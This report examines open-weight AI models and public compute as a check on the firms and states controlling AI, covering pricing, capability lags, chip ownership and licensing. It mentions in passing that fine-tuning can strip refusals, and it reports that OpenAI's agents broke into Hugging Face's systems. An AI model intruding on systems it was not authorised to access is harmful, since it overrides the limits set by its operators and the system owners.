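# Open-weight models and public compute as a counterweight to concentrated control of AI

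## What open weights, public compute and concentrated control mean

Supporters of open-weight models and public compute hope that the two will act as a counterweight to the companies and states that dominate artificial intelligence. A few companies, most of them American, develop the most capable AI systems, and a small, overlapping group owns most of the specialised chips that those systems need. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and then use the model without depending on the developer for access. Critics object that published weights also reach criminals and hostile governments, and that nobody can recall them. Public compute is computing capacity that a public body owns, funds or allocates for purposes other than profit, such as a national supercomputer on which university groups get free time.

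### Weights, and the difference between training and running

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It converts text to numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as numerical parameters that a model learns during training and uses to map inputs to outputs. A few files of code describe the architecture, meaning which number multiplies which, but almost everything the model can do comes from the weights.

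Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats these steps many times. For a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), this takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights. Each request is cheap compared with training, but every request adds to the cost. Someone who downloads the weights therefore avoids the cost of training but has to pay to run the model.

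Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller and more selective set of examples, such as legal documents or text in a language with few speakers. CSET points out that it takes far less compute than the original training, which is much of why published weights are useful to people who could never train a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour the developer added, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also build on finished models. IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI made its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by altering some of the layers of the earlier Kimi K3 and putting the model through a large round of reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) across hundreds of fields.

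Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and uses them to train its own model. The developer does not need the strong model's weights, only an ordinary customer account that the provider does not notice and close. Distillation can therefore transfer some of a closed model's ability to an open one while the closed model's weights stay private.

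### Degrees of openness

Developers can publish or withhold each part of a model separately, so openness comes in degrees. OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, describes a spectrum from systems that nobody outside the company can access to models whose parts are all published. Three points on this spectrum matter most for the debate about control.

| Degree | What outsiders get | What they can do without the developer | A current model |
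|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An account on someone else's machines | Nothing once the host ends the service | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Open weights | The weights, under the developer's licence | Run, fine-tune and keep the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Open-source AI | Weights, code and a full account of the training data | All of that, and study how the model came about or build an equivalent | Apertus |

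Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a closed model, meaning that outsiders can use it only through its developer or a licensed host. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the available channels as Anthropic's own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The host of a closed model can monitor each request, limit what a customer does and end the customer's access. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, but customers have no right to continued access after that date.

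Four days before that release, Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on a machine with no connection to Moonshot, and can keep doing so if Moonshot goes bankrupt or changes its mind about sharing them. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence requires a company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. It also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

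Because of those conditions, Kimi K3.1 Pro is not open-source AI as defined by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. A large hosting company that must first sign an agreement with Moonshot lacks the first of these freedoms. The definition also requires the developer to release three things under terms that the Initiative approves: the parameters, which include the weights; the complete code for training and running the system; and information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. Developers resist the last requirement most. They may withhold data that they cannot lawfully share,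 but they must describe all the data, say where it came from and how it was filtered, and list what others can obtain and where.

Few models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data information the Initiative asks for. Apertus is the usual example of a model that goes further. A Swiss public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla reports, released the weights, data and training code. Apertus is also an example of public AI, meaning models and services that a public body builds or runs and that are open to all and answerable to the public.

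The Linux Foundation, an industry body for shared software, classifies models somewhat differently. Its framework, which the OECD reproduces, lists seventeen components of a complete release and defines three classes. An "Open Model" comes with its architecture, weights and basic documentation under standard open licences. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not qualify, because Moonshot wrote its own licence. "Open Tooling" adds the training and testing code and key datasets. "Open Science" adds the raw training data, the logs and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training. The OECD prefers the term "open-weight" for a model with downloadable weights, since weights result from training on data and are not source code in the ordinary sense.

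Moving from hosted access to open weights affects control more than moving from open weights to open source, because it lets users keep running a model without its developer. Open source also lets outsiders check what went into the model and build another one. This matters for trust and for replacing today's weights when they become outdated.

Many people without suitable machines use open-weight models through a host, an arrangement that fits more than one of the categories. The host can monitor its customers and cut them off, just as Anthropic can. But other companies may offer the same model, so a dissatisfied customer may be able to switch hosts and keep using it.

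### Why weights are of little use without compute

Kimi K3, whose size K3.1 Pro shares, shows how much machinery a set of weights can demand. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters and a storage format of 4 bits for each weight. The arithmetic is short:

- 2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits.
- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.
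- 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip = 9.93, so ten chips.

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI), has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them hold 1,410 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes after the weights are loaded. That is far too little, because a running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and more of it for longer texts and more simultaneous users. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens at once. The storage format also keeps a scaling factor for each small block of weights, which adds a few per cent. Ten chips is therefore a lower bound. A standard server holds eight, so an operator with H200s would need at least two servers. At 16 bits per weight, a more usual precision for uncompressed models, the file would grow to 5.6 terabytes and the lower bound to forty chips.

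Kimi K3's "mixture of experts" design saves a great deal of calculation but hardly any memory. Its layers contain 896 separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them, plus some shared parts. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion weights, under 4% of the total. The next token may need different experts, though, so all of them have to be within reach. IT之家 notes that a model people can download is far from one they can run at home, and that a single consumer graphics card has essentially no chance of running this one.

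Smaller open-weight models run on modest hardware but are less capable. Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of capability tests, and the best that fits on one chip twenty-three points below.

This report treats open weights and public compute together because each is of limited use without the other. The right to download a model does little for a university or small state that lacks the hardware to run it. The operators of a public supercomputer who have no good weights to load can train their own model, but the OECD observes that few institutions have enough compute to train an advanced one.

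### Who holds each layer of production

An AI service depends on chips, data centres, data, models and a way to reach users. Control of one layer does not necessarily bring control of the next, and concentration figures differ considerably between layers.

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most leading designs, including Nvidia's. Google is the main exception to the dependence on Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google has around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on chips Google designed, while the other big cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Nvidia also relies on them, as its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to disclosures used in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip data. Governments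 also have some control over the supply of chips, chiefly through US export controls that limit what Chinese firms can buy.

Ownership of installed AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* converts the various chips into a common unit and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud firms. These estimates rest partly on analysts' guesses about who bought which chips, and the dataset misses some owners, so the second digit of a figure like 71% is unreliable, but ownership would still be highly concentrated even if the estimates were off by a sizeable amount.

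The firms that own this capacity are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still gives less than half, so large cloud providers hold a good part of the world's AI hardware that the leading developers don't use.

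Data is the layer with the poorest figures. Developers assemble training sets from public web pages, licensed archives, human annotators and their own users' activity, and nearly all of them keep the composition secret. Mozilla counted zero disclosures in sixteen open releases, which is about as close to a measurement as there is, even though developers of open models are more inclined to share than others.

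Closed American models lead, and open-weight models, mostly Chinese, follow. Mozilla's snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index for 1 September 2026 had closed models in the top four places and open-weight models in the next four. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new closed flagships within ten days of each other. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' working sessions, the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came thirteenth overall. Some closed models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which is on TecAdmin's list for November.

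Whether American or Chinese models are more widely distributed depends on which users are counted. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports two measures that seem to conflict. According to an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, American models had 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. On OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many different models, Chinese laboratories produced 73% of tokens in the latest week as of 3 December and American ones 19%. The measures probably differ because members of the public install apps from brands they know, while developers on a routing service can compare prices and switch with a line of code. OpenRouter's figures also exclude direct purchases from providers, which make up much of the large corporate spending.

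A few firms operate at several layers. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models and reaches billions of people through its search engine and phones. Amazon designs chips, rents out compute and sells access to Anthropic's models. On 1 December 2026, it also began publishing an open-weight model of its own.

### Four kinds of control

People who worry about concentrated control of AI often have different things in mind, and the remedies bear on them differently.

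A provider with few rivals can charge more than it could in a competitive market. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, while Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service. Publishers of open weights raise prices too. By Mozilla's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level in August 2026. But when the weights are public, another host can undercut the developer.

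Anthropic sells a second version of Fable 5.2, called Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can get it only by passing one of Anthropic's verification programmes or buying one of its corporate security products. A private company therefore decides which hospitals, banks and governments have the less restricted version, though there may be excellent reasons for this.

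*Deciding what a system will do.* The developer chooses what the model refuses, how it handles contested subjects and which abilities it has. Publishing the weights gives part of this power to whoever fine-tunes them, but the developer keeps the rest. Moonshot, for instance, removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems in one internal security test, compared with 90.5% for an unreleased version without the restriction.

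Whoever controls an AI system could also use it to gain political or military power, without selling anything. A government could use AI to watch its population or plan operations against a rival. A company or faction could use it to do work that once required the cooperation of many people, some of whom might have refused. Unlike the prices, access and behaviour that a provider sets for its customers, this kind of power affects people who were never customers and cannot avoid it by cancelling a subscription.

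### The counterweight argument

In this report, a counterweight is an alternative that makes the controller less able to impose terms. It qualifies if the controller would have to offer different terms because it exists, even if it is worse than the controller's own system and people rarely use it. For example, a tenant who could rent another tolerable flat can bargain over the rent without moving.

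This idea is more demanding than the one in much of the publicity for open models. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo, it wrote that customers had said open weights "put them in control of their AI". A firm that runs Ergo on its own servers may well have that control, but this does not necessarily make any of the large providers, including Amazon, less able to dictate terms to everybody else.

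With these terms in place, the case for open weights and public compute comes down to five premises:

1. A few companies and states control the most capable AI systems and the compute behind them.
2. This concentration does harm, or makes serious harm much more likely.
3. Open weights, public compute or the two together give other people a real alternative, good enough to work as a counterweight.
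4. The alternative will last: developers will keep publishing capable weights, and public bodies will keep paying for machines.
5. The dangers that the alternative adds are smaller than the harm it prevents.

If all five hold, governments have good reason to protect the publication of weights and to spend money on public machines.

Much of premise 3 depends on the lag, the time between when a capability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. A model that is a year behind may be good enough to translate letters but useless for defending a network against an attacker with the newest tools.

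Premise 5 is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what other models and existing tools already make possible. That risk depends partly on the rules for publication and on durable safeguards, which are protections that still work after others have the weights and can fine-tune them. One proposal, tiered release, would base how openly a model may be released on its tested capabilities, so a government could welcome the publication of most models and forbid the publication of a few.

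The premises can also be true for some of the four kinds of control and false for others. An open-weight model that any host can offer for a quarter of the price is an obvious candidate to counter high prices. It is much less obvious how the same model would help a citizen whose government uses a frontier model for surveillance, so someone could consistently accept the argument about prices and reject it about surveillance.

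## Open weights as a way to leave a provider

The better an open-weight model is and the less it costs to run, the more it holds down the price of a closed one.

### The price ceiling

Suppose that a closed model is worth C to a customer for some job and that the provider charges p. The customer gains C − p from buying it. An open-weight model is worth O for the same job and costs h to host, so it gives a gain of O − h. The customer stays with the closed model only if

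C − p ≥ O − h,

which rearranges to

p ≤ h + (C − O).

The most the provider can charge is the cost of hosting the open model plus the extra value of using the closed one. The price also can't exceed C, because nobody pays more for a job than it is worth.

With C = 10, O = 9 and h = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A customer who pays 1.5 keeps 8.5, the same as with the open model. Without the open model or any other rival, the provider could charge up to 10, so the open model can save this customer 8.5 even if the customer never runs it.

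If the open model can't do the job at all, O = 0 and the formula gives 10.5. That is more than the job is worth, so the ceiling is the full value of 10. Open models therefore constrain the provider least on tasks that only frontier models can do.

For most customers, h is whatever the cheapest host charges. Hosts compete to serve the same weights. Epoch AI's data includes copies of Chinese models served by two American hosting companies, Fireworks and Together. But running a very large model alone is expensive. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of Mozilla's report, puts the minimum for serving Kimi K3 at eight servers with eight chips each, far more than the ten chips needed just to hold its weights. The owner pays for all 64 chips however many requests they handle, so h per request is low for a busy host and very high for a small firm running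 the model alone.

In practice, a provider can charge more than the formula suggests. A customer who switches has to rewrite the instructions, test the new model and retrain the staff. If that costs s, the ceiling rises to h + s + (C − O), and with s = 2 the customer in the example would accept a price of up to 3.5. Providers also tend to post one price for everybody. If enough customers have jobs that no open model can do, a provider may keep the price high and let the customers with easy jobs leave.

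Rival closed models also cap prices, but the companies selling them can raise their own prices or leave the market, whereas anyone with the hardware can keep hosting an open model.

### How far behind open models are

Nobody measures C − O directly. Researchers measure the lag instead, with estimates from Epoch AI, Mozilla, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two narrower results from the autumn.

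| Source | Date | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
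| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Days since closed models reached the same score | 93 (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 (Amazon's Ergo) |

Epoch AI's May estimate of four months is an average over the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available by then, found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model, and counted the days since.

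"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated its index each time, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, between GPT-5's 150.0 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 (November 2025), so on scores alone it was at least five months behind. But its margin of error runs from about 148 to 159, so under the first test it could count as level with a newer model.

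The true gap is probably larger than either figure. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares separate sets of public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host may serve a degraded copy of the model.

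UK AISI tested only cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The institute also ran it ten times against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and the institute declined to predict whether open models would match them.

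The leading open model was still three months behind when Raschka published on 3 December 2026. In June, the AI company Doubleword had predicted that the lag would vanish on that date. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and extended it to zero.

### From months to capability

How much a lag of a few months reduces a model's value depends largely on how fast models improve. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks only 1/2^(L/D) as long as the leading model can. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag halves the task length, and a twelve-month lag reduces it to an eighth.

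Mozilla did this calculation with data from METR, a research organisation that measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. It used a 5.5-month doubling time for closed models, so with a 4.4-month lead they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would manage about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours and neither is for tasks over twelve. These cutoffs are too neat, since a model that succeeds half the time at a given length is hardly dependable there, and closed models have improved since February. But the basic idea seems right. With the same lag, O may be almost equal to C for a customer with one-hour jobs and close to zero for one with ten-hour jobs.

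### What Kimi K3 showed

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, written before the weights were out, cut its estimate of the gap to three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index and first in a ranking based on developers' blind comparisons of website code.

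The gap between open and closed models narrowed abruptly on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. According to UC Today, an earlier edition of Mozilla's report had the best open model at 67.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4%. In the September edition, K3 scored 88.3% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8%. Experts grading professional work still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 to K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies a win rate of about 63% in direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula. Most of these results come from vendors, including Moonshot.

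Government testers found a much wider gap in cybersecurity. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, ran K3 on the same simulated network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. Even so, O was roughly zero in July for a security team that needed a full demonstration of an attack on such software, but very close to C for somebody building a website.

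### Do customers leave?

Open-weight models get a lot of use. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open-weight. Seven of those eight were Chinese, and depending on them carries its own risks. OpenRouter's figures leave out direct purchases, however, and TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at only 1 to 2%. Meta claimed nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models by 2024, but download counts are also a poor measure of use, since one download may serve a million people or never be used.

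Mozilla's survey of developers is more informative about leaving. Half of the respondents used both open and closed models, which makes a threat to leave believable because they already know how the alternative behaves. Mozilla also reports that 51% had put an open model into production and 63% a closed one. When asked what gets in the way of using open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or compute, 24% maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. In terms of the formula, h and s hold back more of these developers than C − O does.

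Price comparisons support the same conclusion. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models 70 to 90% cheaper than closed ones of equal ability. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) compared prices without matching models for ability. He found that the median leading open model was only 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old, and that the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

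UK AISI's cost figures come closest to a direct test of the ceiling, because they cover tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At the developers' list prices, a task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 in one pair, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro in another. If both models always succeed, C − O is zero and the ceiling is h, so Anthropic's prices on these tasks were about 2.5 and 45 times the ceiling. People still pay them, probably because they buy one model for a mixture of jobs and can't tell in advance which ones the cheaper model could do.

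Demirer and colleagues, cited by Björkegren, offer some evidence that open models compete with closed ones, having found that the two groups' shares of one marketplace move with their relative prices and abilities. It is harder to show that closed providers have lowered prices as a result. The price of work at the level of the original GPT-4 fell fifty-fold in three years, and according to UC Today Mozilla gives open weights most of the credit, but better chips and software must account for some of the fall. The price cuts by DeepSeek and MiniMax reported in PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* came after two American companies released open models, so in that case publishers of open weights were competing with one another. Anthropic still charges four times as much for Fable 5.2 as Moonshot does for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier,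 Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August, even though they judged Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the same coding jobs. Open weights have given people a cheap way to do ordinary work, but it is much less clear that they have lowered the price of the newest closed models.

### What bond markets made of it

Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, looked for the effect in financial markets. He tracked interest rates on US government bonds from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. His regression accounted for overlapping windows and the general trend.

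Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference, 27 to 30 basis points, would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two kinds of release had the same effect. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some checks it could hardly be distinguished from the trend. When all 47 releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

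Investors may therefore expect open and closed AI to affect the economy differently, but bond yields don't show how. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more firms to borrow and invest, or that investors expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. The result also depends on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bonds.

Share prices are more direct evidence about the price ceiling. If open models cut the profits of closed providers, shares in the big American AI firms should fall when a strong open model is released. In 2023–24, these shares did worse after open releases than after closed ones, but many of the estimates were too noisy to rely on. Over the full period, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better after open releases.

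### When a provider restricts access

A provider can also refuse to sell. Suppose the customer in the first example pays 1 for the closed model and so gains 9. If the provider cuts the customer off, the open model still gives 8.5, less the cost of moving. With O = 0, the customer loses the whole 9.

A mild case of a provider limiting access occurred in July 2026, when Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions soon after K3's launch, according to Interconnects. Developers could still use the model through its programming interface. The weights weren't public yet, so no other company could serve the customers Moonshot turned away. Publishing the weights removed that obstacle, but Moonshot was struggling with a surge in demand, and another host would still have needed spare machines to meet it.

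Anthropic deliberately limits who can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser cybersecurity safeguards. An open-weight model can do part of the same work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. K3's results on the Chrome flaws suggest that open models can't do all of it, because they were furthest behind in cybersecurity, the same field in which Anthropic restricts access.

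A more serious case is a provider ending service to an organisation that has built its daily work around one model. Open weights should help a good deal here, since they offer what UK AISI calls "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate". But the organisation must prepare by testing an open model on its own work, securing a host with the capacity to run it, and making sure it controls the harness, the software that determines what a model can see, remember and do. Mozilla reports that changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model, and a customer who rents both from one company may lose both at once.

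### If AI speeds up AI research

All of this assumes that a lag of a few months will matter about as much in the future as it does now, which could be wrong if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. With a four-month lag, if the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the leader handles tasks twice as long as the follower does. If it doubles every month, the factor is 16, and if it doubles every two weeks, the factor is about 256. The leading laboratory would also have its newest model to itself for a while before selling access to anyone. A lag that is tolerable today could then give one company a lead that nobody could close.

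The reply is that followers would speed up too, because they can use open-weight models in their own research. Interconnects argues that catching up costs less than making an advance first. Moonshot claims that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the ratio between leader and follower stays at two however fast both improve. Open models may also slow the leaders down by cutting into the profits that pay for the next model. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Interconnects agrees about the direction of the effect but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies.

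The lag would probably not shrink in proportion. Once AI systems do the research, its pace depends heavily on how many of them a laboratory can run, and Chinese companies have only a small share of the world's AI compute. The lag may not matter much for prices, because an open model that can check a contract today will still be able to do so next year, even if the best models have improved. It matters far more in a contest such as network defence.

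## Who supplies open weights, and whether supply will last

Open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge only as long as somebody keeps publishing new open models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that nobody can recall published weights, because copies spread to mirror sites and file-sharing networks. But a developer can keep its next model private, and the old weights then become less useful to customers who want to leave a closed provider.

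If all developers stopped publishing open weights, open models would fall another month behind closed ones every month. A four-month lag would become 16 months after a year. If task length kept doubling every four months, closed models could then handle tasks 16 times as long as open models could (2^(16/4)), up from twice as long. Users could still run the old open models, probably more cheaply as chips improve, and fine-tune them for new tasks, so the loss would mostly affect people with long or difficult tasks.

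### Why companies give weights away

A company that publishes the weights of an expensive model lets others sell access to it. Suppose a developer could earn 100 as the only host of its model, but only 40 once it has published the weights and other hosts compete. Publishing costs the developer 60 in lost earnings, so it needs at least 60 in other benefits to break even.

A developer that is short of chips gives up less by publishing its weights. If it has only enough machines to earn 50 without publishing, publication costs it 10. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, mentions this shortage among the reasons Chinese start-ups publish, since they struggle to serve customers and train their next model at the same time. American chip controls may help keep Chinese models open, because a Chinese company with plenty of chips would have more to lose by publishing.

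Open releases also attract attention. Webster writes that the reaction to DeepSeek showed other start-ups how releasing models openly could help them find investors and staff, and that people who use Alibaba's Qwen models might bring more business to Chinese cloud companies. This motive is strongest for little-known developers, and it weakens once they can attract customers without giving away their best work.

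Chip and cloud companies have a more durable motive, because free models make the hardware they sell or rent out more useful. According to CEPA, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and IBM were among the signatories of a joint letter in 2026 against a ban on open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, stresses that customers with open weights avoid dependence on a single provider. Those customers still have to buy or rent hardware. The motive would weaken if a signatory began to earn more from its own closed models than from selling capacity. It would also weaken if the best open models ran better on a rival's chips, and DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's.

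A company that is behind its competitors can also publish its models to weaken the leaders. The Centre for Future Generations attributes this motive to Meta, which releases some models openly to undercut closed competitors while keeping its most advanced systems to itself. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so cheap models do it little harm. It would lose this motive if it had a leading model that it could sell at a high price.

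Chinese companies also publish open weights with their government's encouragement. The Jamestown Foundation explains that China can't accumulate hardware as America does, so it compensates by releasing models for developers around the world to improve. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China, and claimed that "the monetization phase has begun". Commercial motives would explain many of the same releases, so the releases alone don't prove such a strategy. But the state can stop them, as Webster says. He doubts it would do so out of fear of dissidents, since China already monitors its internet closely, and thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt it.

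### Licences and the label "open source"

A developer can publish weights and still keep some of the revenue by attaching conditions to the licence. Martin Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* (June 2026) described a general tightening of licences. Kimi K2.6 required very large products to display its name, and the French company Mistral restricted some commercial use, though DeepSeek's terms had become more permissive. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro also requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with its developer, Moonshot.

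That last condition can raise the price ceiling on closed models. If the developer charges hosts a fee f of its choosing for each job, the ceiling rises from h + (C − O) to h + f + (C − O). The developer could also refuse to deal with large hosts, leaving customers to choose between the developer's own service, small hosts and their own machines.

Licences mostly restrain companies that worry about lawsuits. The Centre for Future Generations cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A restrictive licence can therefore keep out the cloud companies whose competition lowers prices, while doing little to stop a criminal who downloads the same model.

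Companies often call open-weight models "open source". Meta used the term for its Llama models, even though the licence prohibited some uses and required the very largest companies to ask permission. Critics call this openwashing. Buyers who trust the label may expect training data or unrestricted rights to modify and share the model. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights don't necessarily bring either. Lawmakers may also give large companies exemptions intended for people who share software freely.

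### What openness leaves in the same hands

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against relying on openness in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that open models let people examine, reuse and extend existing work, but conclude that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power. An AI system also needs data, human labour, software frameworks and compute, and a few large companies control most of these. Someone who builds on a published model still needs these companies in order to run it at scale, reach customers and train a successor. The companies can also profit from what outsiders build. Meta, for example, created PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, so it can easily adopt work that other people do in PyTorch.

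Kimi K3 fits this argument fairly well. Hosting it takes at least 64 chips in practice. Most users would have to rent these, and the hosts buy most of their chips from Nvidia, so a customer who leaves Anthropic for an open model may end up paying a different large company.

Customers may pay much less for open-weight models, because competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes. Amazon owns its servers, but it can't charge a monopoly price for a model that Microsoft also sells. Outsiders can also test open weights as often as they like without the developer's permission, and examine the calculations inside the model. However, weights alone don't reveal what data the model was trained on, and the House committee warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary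 evaluations miss.

The reply seems right about today's prices, since an open model can get customers better terms without any change in ownership. But it doesn't answer the critics' concern about future supply, because whoever holds the data and compute decides whether there will be a next open model.

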